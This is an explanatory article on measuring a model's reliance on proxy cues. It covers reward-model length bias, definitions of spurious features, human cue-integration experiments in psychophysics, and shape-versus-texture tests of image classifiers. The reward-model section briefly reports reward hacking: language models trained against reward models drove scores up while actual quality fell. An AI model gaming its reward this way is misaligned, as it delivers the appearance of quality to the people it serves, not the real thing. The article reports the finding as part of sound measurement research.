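# Measuring how much a model relies on a proxy versus the intended signal

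## What does it mean to rely on a proxy that really is informative?

A model trained on labelled examples learns to use whatever in its input helps predict the label. A *cue* is any feature of the input that carries information about the label. Designers usually want the model to use one particular cue, the *intended signal*. The training data usually also contain *proxies*, which are cues that agree with the intended signal most of the time but that nobody wanted the model to use. (Many papers call the intended signal the core feature and the proxy a spurious or shortcut feature.) *Salient Imagenet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) recounts the textbook case, in which a classifier trained to tell cows from camels on photographs that mostly showed cows in green pasture failed on cows standing on sand.

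Pasture is decent evidence that a cow is present, even though it doesn't define a cow, and many proxies are informative in the same way. If a proxy matched the training labels only by chance, any use of it would be a mistake, and detecting that use would be enough. When a proxy carries real information, we need to ask how much the model's output depends on it and how much on the intended signal. A model's *reliance* on a cue is the degree to which its output depends on that cue.

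Suppose a model scores answers to questions, and its designers want the score to reflect correctness. In the training data, longer answers are somewhat more often correct, perhaps because an answer that works through its steps tends to be both longer and more accurate. After training, the score might depend on evidence of correctness, on length, or on both. Any of these would predict correctness better than guessing on new answers of the same kind.

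### Reward models

A scorer like this is a *reward model*. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $a$ and returns a single number $r(x,a)$, which developers use to train another model or to choose among its outputs. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks of the answer have largely replaced reward models. Developers still use reward models for tasks such as clinical counselling and creative writing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) argues that a program cannot verify quality in these tasks and that no rubric can fully describe it.

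The training data are comparisons. Each item holds a prompt, an answer $a^+$ that a judge preferred and an answer $a^-$ that the judge rejected. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, ties the probability of a preference to the gap between two scores:

$$\Pr(a^+ \text{ preferred to } a^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a^+) - r(x,a^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this amounts to logistic regression on score differences. Because only the gap matters, adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

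*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the label used in Bradley-Terry training records which answer the judge preferred, but not which qualities decided it or how much each counted. If the preferred answer was both longer and more correct, the data fit a model that rewards length as well as one that rewards correctness. Telling the two models apart requires enough comparisons in which the longer answer isn't the more correct one.

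Reward models are themselves proxies. Developers want good answers, but they use human preferences to stand in for quality and a reward model to stand in for those preferences. A reward model that uses length adds another proxy. Human preferences can diverge from quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that in medical question answering, the preferred answers were systematically longer than the rejected ones and tended to score lower on the criteria that matter for safety. Reward models can also diverge from the preferences they represent. Baldo and colleagues trained language models against reward models and found that the reward score kept rising after outside measures of quality had begun to fall.

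### Predictivity, availability, encoding and reliance

People often confuse four properties of a cue, but a cue can have any one of them to a high degree and lack another.

*Predictivity* is how often a cue, used alone, gives the right answer on a stated set of data. The same cue can have very different predictivity on different data, as length shows. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that always choosing the longer answer agreed with the recorded preference 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time in three preference datasets. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), where the researchers generated outputs at set levels of quality, the longer output was the better one in 99.3% of the original human comparisons. The human judges picked the better one only 66.9% of the time, so choosing by length would have been more accurate on that data. For reasoning models, which write out long working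 before they answer, longer responses can be less likely to be correct. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that incorrect responses were longer than correct ones in all four pairings of model and dataset. On the MATH problems, incorrect responses averaged over 6,000 tokens (word fragments), against fewer than 3,000 for correct ones. Hard questions may cause both the length and the errors, but a scorer that had learned to favour length would still be relying on a reversed cue.

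*Availability* is how easily a model can extract a cue from the input, regardless of how predictive the cue is. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied availability and predictivity separately in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They generated pairs of cues with known predictivity, embedded each pair in a vector of 100 numbers, and made one cue more available by scaling up its share of the vector. When both cues were 90% predictive, neural networks favoured the amplified one. With enough amplification, they could favour it even when it was the less predictive cue. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it. In images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, an image classifier likewise favoured whichever shape covered more pixels.

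Something similar may happen in reward models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* argues that in mathematics, a Bradley-Terry model has trouble learning to judge whether an answer is correct, because that requires symbolic checking, so it relies on how detailed the solution looks. If so, detail is the more available cue, even though correctness is more predictive.

A model *encodes* a cue when the cue can be recovered from its internal activations. The standard tool for this is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from those activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*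 (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could recover the count accurately from positions showing the objects, yet swapping in other activations there no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, the swap changed predictions even though the probe recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces the explicit form of this distinction to Elazar and colleagues, who in 2021 removed the information a probe had found and measured the effect on the model's behaviour. The probe's performance was a poor guide to how much the removal hurt the model's performance on the task.

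*Reliance*, finally, concerns the output. A model relies on a cue to the extent that its output would differ if the cue differed and everything else stayed put. High predictivity does not guarantee it, and low predictivity does not rule it out. For the three datasets above, Singhal and colleagues also trained reward models and correlated reward with length across eight answers to the same prompt:

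| Dataset | Longer answer is the preferred one | Reward model agrees with the preference | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (questions, human labels) | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack (technical questions, upvotes) | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD (dialogue, synthetic labels) | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The correlation between length and reward is strongest in the dataset where length is least predictive. This suggests that the reward relies on length but doesn't establish it, because longer answers may also contain more, and the reward may respond to that content. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may be legitimate to reward when it reflects informativeness.

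A model's reliance on a proxy can even have the opposite sign from the proxy's predictivity. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics and found that an older one gave higher scores to wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to counter length bias, gave wordy answers lower scores even when they were correct.

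### When a proxy counts as spurious

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a formal definition that suits informative proxies. Write $s$ for the intended signal, $p$ for the proxy and $y$ for the label. The proxy is spurious when

$$p \not\perp y \mid s \ \text{ in training}, \qquad p \perp y \mid s \ \text{ in deployment},$$

where $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of" and the bar means "given". In words, the proxy tells you something about the label that the intended signal leaves open, but only on the training distribution. Once the model is in use, anyone who knows the intended signal learns nothing more from the proxy.

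This leaves room for a spurious feature only if the intended signal $s$ is imperfect, because no proxy can add information about the label if $s$ already determines it. The reward model in the opening example has only evidence of correctness (whether the steps follow, whether the facts look right), and that evidence is noisy enough for length to help predict the label.

Singla and Feizi distinguish core from spurious features differently. They define core features as always part of the object, and spurious features as ones that tend to occur alongside it but aren't part of it, like the fingers in photographs of sticking plasters. This definition doesn't refer to deployment. By this standard, length is spurious to correctness on any dataset, because it isn't part of what makes an answer correct.

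A third definition is based on what the designers truly value. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) calls a feature spurious if the expected true reward, given the prompt and the other listed features, does not depend on it. Length is therefore spurious if the list includes correctness, but it may count as relevant if the list contains only surface attributes such as length, politeness and hedging, because it then stands in for the unlisted correctness. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that partly informative features can count as relevant for this reason. The three definitions therefore disagree about exactly those proxies that carry real information. They disagree about whether a model *ought* to use length, and one can measure how much it does without settling that.

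### Two models with the same accuracy

A small artificial example shows why test accuracy cannot measure how much a model relies on a proxy. It simplifies the set-up of Hermann and colleagues only by making the two cues independent given the label. The label $y$ is $+1$ for a correct answer and $-1$ for an incorrect one, equally often. The model's inputs are two numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. The intended signal $s$ has mean $1.28y$ and the proxy $p$ has mean $0.84y$. The sign of $s$ alone gives the right label 90% of the time, and the sign of $p$ alone gives it 80%.

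Model A answers with the sign of $s$. Model B answers with the sign of $0.3s + 0.7p$. The coefficients are the *cue weights*: 1 and 0 for model A, 0.3 and 0.7 for model B. A weighted sum of normal variables is again normal, so a model with weights $w_s$ and $w_p$ is right with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.28\,w_s + 0.84\,w_p}{\sqrt{w_s^2 + w_p^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For A this is $\Phi(1.28)$, or 90%. For B the numerator is $0.384 + 0.588 = 0.972$ and the denominator 0.762, which gives $\Phi(1.28)$ again. B puts more than twice as much weight on the proxy as on the intended signal, and its accuracy is the same.

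Suppose the data change but the models stay fixed. If the proxy reverses, so that its mean becomes $-0.84y$, B's numerator falls to $0.384 - 0.588 = -0.204$ and its accuracy falls to $\Phi(-0.27)$, about 39%, which is worse than chance. If the proxy instead becomes uninformative (mean zero), B is still 69% accurate.

| Test data | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy as in training | 90% | 90% |
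| Proxy carries no information | 90% | 69% |
| Proxy reversed | 90% | 39% |

The definition by Tanaka and colleagues describes the middle row. A reversal is more severe because the proxy still carries information in deployment, but the model uses it in the wrong direction.

Even on the original test data, the two models give different answers on about 15% of inputs. Each is right on roughly half of those, and accuracy counts errors without regard to which inputs they fall on, so the differences cancel. Regressing B's score on both cues across the test inputs would still recover the weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Lamparth and colleagues define linear reliance this way, as the coefficients of the best linear approximation to a reward model's score, and they stress that these coefficients depend on the model, the chosen features and the data. A real network's score is not a simple sum, so another dataset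 can give different coefficients.

Other formal measures of reliance can give different numbers. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) replaces the intended signal with an independent draw, leaves the proxy in place, and takes the covariance between the model's output and the true label. For the scores here, that gives 0 for A and $0.7 \times 0.84 \approx 0.59$ for B. Tanaka and colleagues measure how much the output varies with the proxy when the intended signal is held fixed in deployment. That variance is 0 for A and, if the proxy keeps its variance of 1, $0.7^2 = 0.49$ for B. Both measures distinguish the two models, while accuracy on ordinary test data does not.

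Tanaka and colleagues also give a practical example, in which they trained a model to predict which of two numerical optimisation algorithms would do better on a given function, using 59 statistics of sampled function values. Both algorithms use only the rank order of the values, so stretching the values without reordering them changes 23 of the statistics but not the correct prediction. On ordinary test functions, the model with all 59 statistics explained 85% of the variance, against 45% for a model restricted to the 36 statistics that stretching doesn't change. On stretched functions, the full model explained only 23%, while the restricted model still explained 45%. Testing only on ordinary functions would therefore have clearly favoured the full model. However, when Tanaka and colleagues allowed for a different choice of benchmark functions, the fall in the full model's performance held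 up, but its ranking below the restricted model became uncertain.

A is not necessarily the better model. As long as the proxy behaves as it did in training, A discards useful evidence, and a rule that gives $p$ a smaller share than B does would be right about 94% of the time. Hermann and colleagues likewise treat some reliance on a correlated shortcut as statistically optimal and count only the rest as bias. Fein and colleagues hold reward models to a stricter standard, under which length should not affect the reward once correctness is fixed. The 94% rule fails that standard because it has no direct measure of correctness and uses length as part of its evidence, so it scores the longer of two equally correct answers higher. A designer has reason to accept this if they expect length and correctness to stay linked wherever the scores are used, but has reason to reject it if they expect someone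 to start producing longer answers to raise their scores.

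## How do psychophysicists measure the weight a person gives each cue?

Psychophysicists, who study how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, had to solve this problem for human observers. Someone who looks at a cup while holding it has two cues to its size, sight and touch. The cues nearly always agree, so we can't tell from correct judgements how much the person relies on each.

Early experiments made sight and touch disagree. In 1964 Rock and Victor had people grasp a square while looking at it through a lens that made it look like a rectangle. People reported a rectangle, and the effect became known as visual capture. Later work on surface roughness found that touch counted about as much as sight. Ernst and Banks (2002) proposed that both results follow a single rule, in which people average the two senses and weight each in proportion to how precise it is for the property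 being judged.

### The experiment, step by step

Ernst and Banks asked four people to judge the height of a raised horizontal bar by sight, by touch with finger and thumb, or both. The bar was simulated: observers saw it as a pattern of random dots through stereo glasses, and two force-feedback devices pushed back against the finger and thumb where its edges would have been. This let the researchers make the bar's visual height different from its felt height.

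They began with each sense alone. On every trial the observer met two bars in turn, for one second each, and indicated which was taller. One bar, the standard, was always 55 mm tall, and the other, the comparison, varied. The proportion of trials on which the observer picks the comparison rises along an S-shaped curve as the comparison gets taller:

$$\Pr(\text{comparison judged taller}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c - \mathrm{PSE}}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

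Here $c$ is the height of the comparison and $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Now $\sigma$ is the observer's *noise*, the standard deviation of the estimates that the same bar would produce on repeated viewings. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because each trial compares two noisy estimates. The *point of subjective equality* (PSE) is the comparison height at which the observer picks each bar equally often. The *just-noticeable difference* (JND) is how far above the PSE the comparison height must be for the observer to pick the comparison 84% of the time. The JND equals $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so dividing it by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the noise.

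The JND for touch was about 8.5% of the bar's height, or 4.7 mm. For vision, Ernst and Banks made the task harder by shifting the dots randomly in depth, over a range of 0, 67, 133 or 200% of the 3 cm step between the bar and its background. The visual JND rose from about 4% of the bar's height with no shifts to about 20% with the largest range. Vision thus went from roughly twice as precise as touch to less than half as precise.

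The next step predicts the weights. Suppose the observer's combined estimate is $w_V \hat{s}_V + w_H \hat{s}_H$, where $V$ stands for vision, $H$ for touch (haptics), and the weights sum to one. If the two errors are independent, the variance of this estimate is $w_V^2\sigma_V^2 + (1-w_V)^2\sigma_H^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $w_V$ to zero gives the weight that makes the variance smallest:

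$$w_V = \frac{1/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_V^2 + 1/\sigma_H^2}, \qquad \sigma_{VH}^2 = \frac{\sigma_V^2\,\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_H^2}$$

Each sense gets a weight proportional to its inverse variance, and the combined noise $\sigma_{VH}$ is lower than the noise of either sense alone. The prediction has no free parameters, because the single-sense tests already provide both variances.

Finally, observers saw and felt both bars at once. The comparison had the same height for eye and hand. The standard had a seen height $S_V$ and a felt height $S_H$ that differed by 0, 3 or 6 mm in either direction and always averaged 55 mm. The comparison height that matches this conflicting standard shows where between the two heights the observer's estimate fell, and so gives the actual weight:

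$$w_V = \frac{\mathrm{PSE} - S_H}{S_V - S_H}$$

Suppose an observer's noise is 4 mm for vision and 8 mm for touch. The inverse variances are 1/16 and 1/64, a ratio of four to one, so the predicted weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined variance is $16 \times 64 / 80 = 12.8$, so the combined noise is 3.6 mm. If a bar looks 57.5 mm tall and feels 52.5 mm tall, the observer should judge it to be $0.8 \times 57.5 + 0.2 \times 52.5 = 56.5$ mm tall. If the experiment instead finds a PSE of 55 mm, the actual visual weight is $(55 - 52.5)/5 = 0.5$, and the observer relies on touch more than its precision warrants.

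In the real experiment, the measured weights closely matched the predicted ones. With the approximate JNDs, the formula gives a visual weight of about 0.82 with no added noise and 0.15 at the highest noise level. The observers went from relying almost entirely on vision to relying almost entirely on touch. The noise level changed randomly from trial to trial, so they must have set the weights within the second each bar was present. They received no feedback, and when Ernst and Banks questioned them afterwards, none had noticed a conflict between the cues.

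### The same weight can come from different strategies

A person could produce a visual weight of 0.8 without averaging anything. They could go by vision alone on 80% of trials and by touch alone on the other 20%, and their average judgement would still be 56.5 mm. Ernst and Bülthoff, in *Merging the senses into a robust percept*, point out that weights by themselves cannot separate such switching from true integration. The noise can. For the observer in the example, the formulas that Scarfe (2022), in *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration*, sets out for three strategies give:

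| Strategy | Average judgement of the conflicting bar | Noise when the cues agree |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted averaging | 56.5 mm | 3.6 mm |
| Always using the more precise sense | 57.5 mm | 4.0 mm |
| Switching between senses, 80 to 20 | 56.5 mm | 5.1 mm |

Only averaging makes the judgement more precise than the better sense alone. Ernst and Banks found JNDs close to the averaging prediction when observers used both senses. Scarfe objects that the JNDs clearly distinguish averaging from always using the better sense only at the 133% noise level, where the two senses were about equally precise. Ernst and Banks reported no statistical test of the difference. However, an observer who always used the better sense would show a visual weight of either 0 or 1, and the measured weights fell gradually as the noise rose. Together, the weights and the JNDs are stronger evidence for averaging than either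 is alone.

A larger recent experiment shows that the two measures can give different results. Scheller, Aston and colleagues (2026), in *Learning new perceptual skills*, had 78 people judge which of two squares was further away. The cues were binocular disparity (the difference between the two eyes' images), the square's size, and the pitch of a tone that participants had been trained to associate with distance. With disparity and size together, 52 of the 70 people in the analysis were more precise than with their better single cue. With disparity and pitch, only 31 of 63 were more precise, and the group as a whole did not improve. Yet when the researchers added noise to the disparity cue, participants gave it less weight in both pairings. Many people can evidently shift their reliance sensibly between two cues without merging them into one estimate.

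### Why the conflict has to be small

Averaging two cues is reasonable only when both plausibly concern the same thing. Landy, Banks and Knill, in *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration*, imagine a surface whose disparity indicates a slant of 0 degrees, directly facing the viewer, while its texture indicates 60 degrees. Equal weights would give 30 degrees, which fits neither cue. More likely, one of the cues depends on an assumption that has failed. An ellipse in an image usually comes from a circle seen at an angle, so its shape is good evidence of slant. If disparity indicates a very different slant, the object is probably a real ellipse, and an observer should discount the shape cue. A large mismatch can also mean there are two objects. People who hear a voice near a moving puppet perceive the voice as coming from the puppet, but when sight and sound are far enough apart, neither affects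 where people locate the other.

When the conflict between cues is large, people stop combining them, and the PSE no longer measures the weight they give each cue when the cues roughly agree. Their judgments also don't reliably follow the cue they normally weight more. Landy and colleagues describe an experiment by Girshick and Banks in which judgments under large conflicts followed disparity in some conditions and texture in others. In *Image statistics determine the integration of visual cues to motion-in-depth*, observers tended to give more weight to an object's changing image size when judging its motion, but under large conflicts they discounted that cue and saw the object growing or shrinking.

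Conflicts can also be too small. The weight is the shift in the PSE divided by the size of the conflict, so an error of 0.5 mm in the PSE becomes an error of 0.1 in the weight when the conflict is 5 mm, and 0.5 when it is 1 mm. Scarfe cites a recommendation to use conflicts of 1 to 1.5 JNDs, and no more than 2. In Ernst and Banks's experiment, the conflict never exceeded 11% of the bar's height.

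When the conflict is small, even a small bias can distort the measured weight. If the observer in the example overestimated seen heights by 1.25 mm, the conflicting bar would look 58.75 mm tall and the combined estimate would be 57.5 mm, the same as the bar's seen height, so touch would seem to have no weight. A constant bias like this cancels out if it affects the comparison bar equally. It also doesn't affect the result if the researcher uses several sizes of conflict and calculates the weight from the slope of the PSE against conflict size, as Ernst and Banks did.

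### Estimating weights by regression

Psychophysicists can also let every cue vary at random from trial to trial and find out statistically which variations moved the response. If $x_i$ is the value of cue $i$ on a given trial, a logistic regression fits

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{response 1})}{\Pr(\text{response 2})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \cdots$$

to the whole series of choices. Dividing each coefficient by the sum of all of them gives relative weights. *Tailored Perception* uses this procedure to compare how much listeners rely on pitch and on duration when they categorise speech sounds. The method handles many cues at once and needs no specially built conflict trials, because independent random variation produces conflicts of every size. When the response is a number, such as an estimate of when an approaching car will arrive, researchers can analyse it in the same way without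 turning it into a choice.

Oberfeld, Kuta and Jesteadt (2013), in *Factors Limiting Performance in a Multitone Intensity-Discrimination Task*, used trial-by-trial variation to study a cue that people should have ignored. Seven listeners heard sequences of five tones, alternately loud and soft, and the level of each tone varied at random over a range of 12 decibels. In one task, the researchers made only the soft tones slightly louder on half the trials, and listeners had to detect the change. The loud tones carried no information, but they still influenced the listeners' answers, even though the listeners knew they should ignore them and lights gave feedback after every trial.

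In a second task all five tones became louder together, so every tone was informative, but listeners gave the loud ones more weight than the soft ones. This might have been sensible if the loud tones made the soft ones harder to hear accurately, so Oberfeld and colleagues estimated the listeners' internal noise for the full sequence and for sequences with only the soft or only the loud tones. They found no sign that noise was higher in the full sequence, and concluded that the listeners had the information about the soft tones but didn't use it well. Hermann and colleagues found a similar result in neural networks, which favoured whichever cue the researchers had amplified.

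Regression estimates the weights precisely only if the cues vary separately. If two cues have correlation $\rho$, the variance of each estimated coefficient in an ordinary linear regression is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times what it would be if the cues were uncorrelated, which is 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. Cues to the same property are often that strongly correlated in everyday scenes, so experimenters vary them artificially.

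Conflict experiments and regression share a harder problem, which is that changing one cue may change another that nobody is tracking. Landy and colleagues illustrate it with two experiments by Buckley and Frisby on the perceived depth of ridges. When the ridges were real objects, perceived depth rose by about 0.95 mm for every millimetre of depth specified by disparity. When they were images on a computer screen, it rose by less. On a real ridge, the focus of the eye changes along with disparity, so the slope of 0.95 is the sum of two weights:

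$$\text{slope}_{\text{real}} = w_{\text{disparity}} + w_{\text{focus}}, \qquad \text{slope}_{\text{screen}} = w_{\text{disparity}}$$

On a screen, focus always indicates a flat surface, so only disparity contributes to the slope. In a follow-up, viewers looked through pinholes, which make everything about equally sharp at any distance. The results for real ridges then resembled those for the screen. Without the comparison, the whole 0.95 would have looked like the weight of disparity.

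### Weights that noise does not explain

Many experiments with small cue conflicts have confirmed the inverse-variance rule. Landy and colleagues regard it as well supported, though they also list studies that found suboptimal weights. In *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, thirty people judged how heavy objects were. They were more precise when they both saw and felt an object than when they used their better single cue, but less precise than the rule predicts. *Depth perception changes following adaptation to cue-dependent invariants* applies a rival theory of depth perception, in which cues add like vectors and a cue's reliability does not affect its weight.

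Some apparent departures from the rule come from the measurement. The formula uses the noise in each sense, but a JND also includes any noise added when the observer decides. Suppose the observer in the example has 4 mm of decision noise. The single-sense tests would then give variances of $16 + 16 = 32$ and $64 + 16 = 80$, and a predicted visual weight of 0.71. The optimum is still 0.8, so someone who weighted the senses optimally would seem to rely too much on vision.

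Other departures are real, and feedback can cause them. In *Reweighting visual cues by touch* (van Beers, van Mierlo and colleagues, 2011), eight people placed a cylinder flat on a slanted surface that they saw only as a computer image. Monocular cues (the shapes of the squares on a checkerboard) and binocular disparity could indicate different slants. The true slant, which people felt when the cylinder touched down, always matched one cue in the first half of a session and the other in the second half.

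The tilt of the cylinder just before contact was a direct measure of the weight. Suppose a person tilts it to −5 degrees when both cues indicate −5, and to +5 when both indicate +5. If the monocular cue then indicates +5, disparity indicates −5 and the person tilts the cylinder to +1, the monocular weight is 0.6, because +1 is six-tenths of the way from −5 to +5. Van Beers and colleagues ran the experiment with conflicts of 10 and 20 degrees. At 10 degrees, the weights moved towards whichever cue matched the feedback, by about 0.18 over 52 conflict trials, and the difference between the two kinds of feedback was significant after 32. At 20 degrees the weights shifted similarly, but some people seemed to recognise the conflicting surfaces and find the right tilt by trial and error, so the researchers based their conclusion on the 10-degree experiment.

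The inverse-variance rule considers only how much a cue's readings scatter and ignores whether they are wrong on average. Van Beers and colleagues give an example in which cue 1 overestimates slant by 4 degrees with a variance of 5, while cue 2 underestimates it by 2 degrees with a variance of 10. Inverse variance gives cue 1 a weight of 0.67, and the combined estimate is then 2 degrees too high on average. A person who wanted the smallest mean squared error would minimise

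$$\big(4w - 2(1-w)\big)^2 + 5w^2 + 10(1-w)^2,$$

which gives a weight of 0.43 and an average error of about 0.6 degrees. Van Beers and colleagues suggest that people may do something like this when they get feedback. They couldn't exclude other explanations, for instance that the feedback changed people's assumptions about whether the surface was square.

People also weight cues that have no appreciable sensory noise. In *Human curriculum learning of a cue combination task*, Mi and Summerfield (2026) showed participants geometric shapes, each of which made sun or rain more likely. The shapes were easy to see but differed in how strongly they predicted the weather. The correct way to combine them is to add their log odds, so two shapes that each favour sun by 4 to 1 together favour it by 16 to 1. Mi and Summerfield used logistic regression on the participants' choices to estimate the weight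 each person gave each shape, then compared these weights with the true values. Participants who had trained on one shape at a time gave the shapes larger weights than those who had trained on three at once, although the true values were the same for both groups.

### What carries over to models

Researchers can run the conflict experiment on a model because it requires only inputs in which the cues disagree by a known amount and a response that shows which cue prevailed. They can apply regression just as easily. Hidden features that change along with a cue are likely to be a worse problem for text than for ridges, because anyone who lengthens an answer also tends to change its detail, structure or tone.

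The averaging does not carry over in general. Ernst and Bülthoff reserve the word "integration" for combining estimates of the same property in the same units. Eye and hand both estimate height in millimetres, so an estimate between the two is a possible height, and weights that sum to one make sense. Length is not an estimate of correctness in any units, so a conflict experiment on a reward model yields an exchange rate between the two. Suppose the score rises by 0.6 for every correct step in an answer and by 0.1 for every extra 100 words. An answer with one correct step fewer then earns the same score if it is 600 words longer, so the model's point of subjective equality is 600 words.

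Turning this rate into shares requires deciding how many words are comparable to one step. A common choice is to scale each cue by its typical spread in some dataset. If answers typically vary by 2 steps and 300 words, the contributions are 1.2 and 0.3, so length has a share of 20%. If they vary by 2 steps and 1,200 words, length has a share of 50% in the same model.

The predicted weights also can't come from the same source. In the height experiment, a cue deserves less weight when its readings vary more for the same object. A word count doesn't vary for the same text, so an inverse-variance rule that considered only measurement noise would give length all the weight. Length's usefulness as a cue depends on how well it predicts the right answer, as with the shapes in Mi and Summerfield's task, and that has to be estimated from data in which the right answers are known. Researchers have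 also run cue-combination experiments on language models and compared the results with an ideal observer.

Most reward models are deterministic and give the same answer the same score every time, whereas a person may answer differently when shown the same two bars again. As the proxy grows stronger on one fixed prompt, a deterministic model's preference flips abruptly at the PSE, and its JND is zero. Logistic regression can fail on choices this consistent because no finite coefficients fit them best. Regressing the score itself avoids this problem.

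A gradual curve appears only if the researcher pools many different inputs or lets a language model sample its answers at random. With sampling, if the model's internal scores for the two options differ by $\Delta$, it picks the higher-scoring one with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/T})$, where the user sets the temperature $T$. Raising $T$ flattens the curve and widens the JND without making either cue less informative. The PSE does not change, because it is the point where $\Delta$ is zero.

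The warning about large conflicts may also apply to models. A network may not stop combining cues at the same point a person would, but a weight measured when the cues disagree slightly may not hold when they point to entirely different answers, as they usually do in conflict tests for image classifiers.

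## What does a test with conflicting cues show?

The best-known conflict test for image classifiers sets an object's shape against its texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tests which of the two decides the answers of convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image classifiers of the time. In ordinary photographs the two cues agree, since a cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur. Texture alone also predicts the label well. One network the paper reports on analyses images only in patches 9 pixels wide, too small to show most objects' outlines. Its top five guesses still included the right label for 70% of test photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes.

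An elephant's skin is part of the elephant, so texture counts as a core feature by Singla and Feizi's definition. But Geirhos and colleagues describe texture as a possible shortcut. They argue that shape is a more reliable cue because rain, snow and other noise distort textures more than outlines.

### How the test works

Geirhos and colleagues first tested networks on silhouettes and line drawings, which contain little or no texture. The networks did much worse than people, but their lack of training on such pictures could alone explain the errors. The researchers therefore built more natural-looking images in which shape and texture pointed to different answers.

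The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten in each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They added 48 texture images, three per category. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur, and the textures for manufactured objects showed many copies of the object side by side. A style-transfer algorithm redrew the object photographs with the surface patterns of the texture images, producing, for instance, a cat with elephant skin. The researchers made five images for each pairing of shape and texture categories, 1,280 in total, and excluded from the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

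Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. For the networks, the researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 classes onto the same 16 categories. An answer could match the shape, the texture or neither, and the score uses only the first two:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These four CNNs usually went by texture instead, for example classifying a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

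### What training changes

The preference for texture comes largely from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer helped predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that less drastic changes could also produce a shape bias above 50%. They suspected random cropping, a standard step in which the network trains on a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area. A small crop can cut away the outline and leave the texture intact. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. In another series they kept the random crops but added distortions one after another:

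| Training of ResNet-50 (changes add up) | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Stronger distortions and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

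The last network recognised sketches better than the first, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 5.5 points lower. One would expect such a loss if texture is informative and the network uses less of it.

Networks that classify by texture still encode shape. Hermann and colleagues used probes on AlexNet's last convolutional layer to classify images with conflicting shape and texture. The probes recovered the shape category 77.9% of the time and the texture category 65.6% of the time, yet AlexNet's answers followed texture more often than shape.

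### Flaws in the images

The shape-bias score assumes that each image contains one clean shape cue and one clean texture cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the images often don't meet this assumption. The style-transfer algorithm separates "content" from "style" using its own internal features, which may not match what people mean by shape and texture.

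To check whether the conflict images preserved the whole shape, they compared how well networks recognised each class in those images, in silhouettes and in edge drawings. If the shape was preserved, classes that were easy to recognise by shape in one set should have been easy in the others. Shape accuracy on the conflict images correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes. Texture accuracy also correlated with the measures of shape, which suggests that the texture cue contains some outlines. This is unsurprising when, for example, the texture is made of many bottles.

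Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the texture cue also carries colour and that the algorithm spreads it over the background as well as the object. A CNN pools evidence from the whole image, so texture has an advantage because it covers more area. People may have been biased towards shape, because the 16 icons they clicked on were silhouettes. Burgert and colleagues prefer to remove one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy falls.

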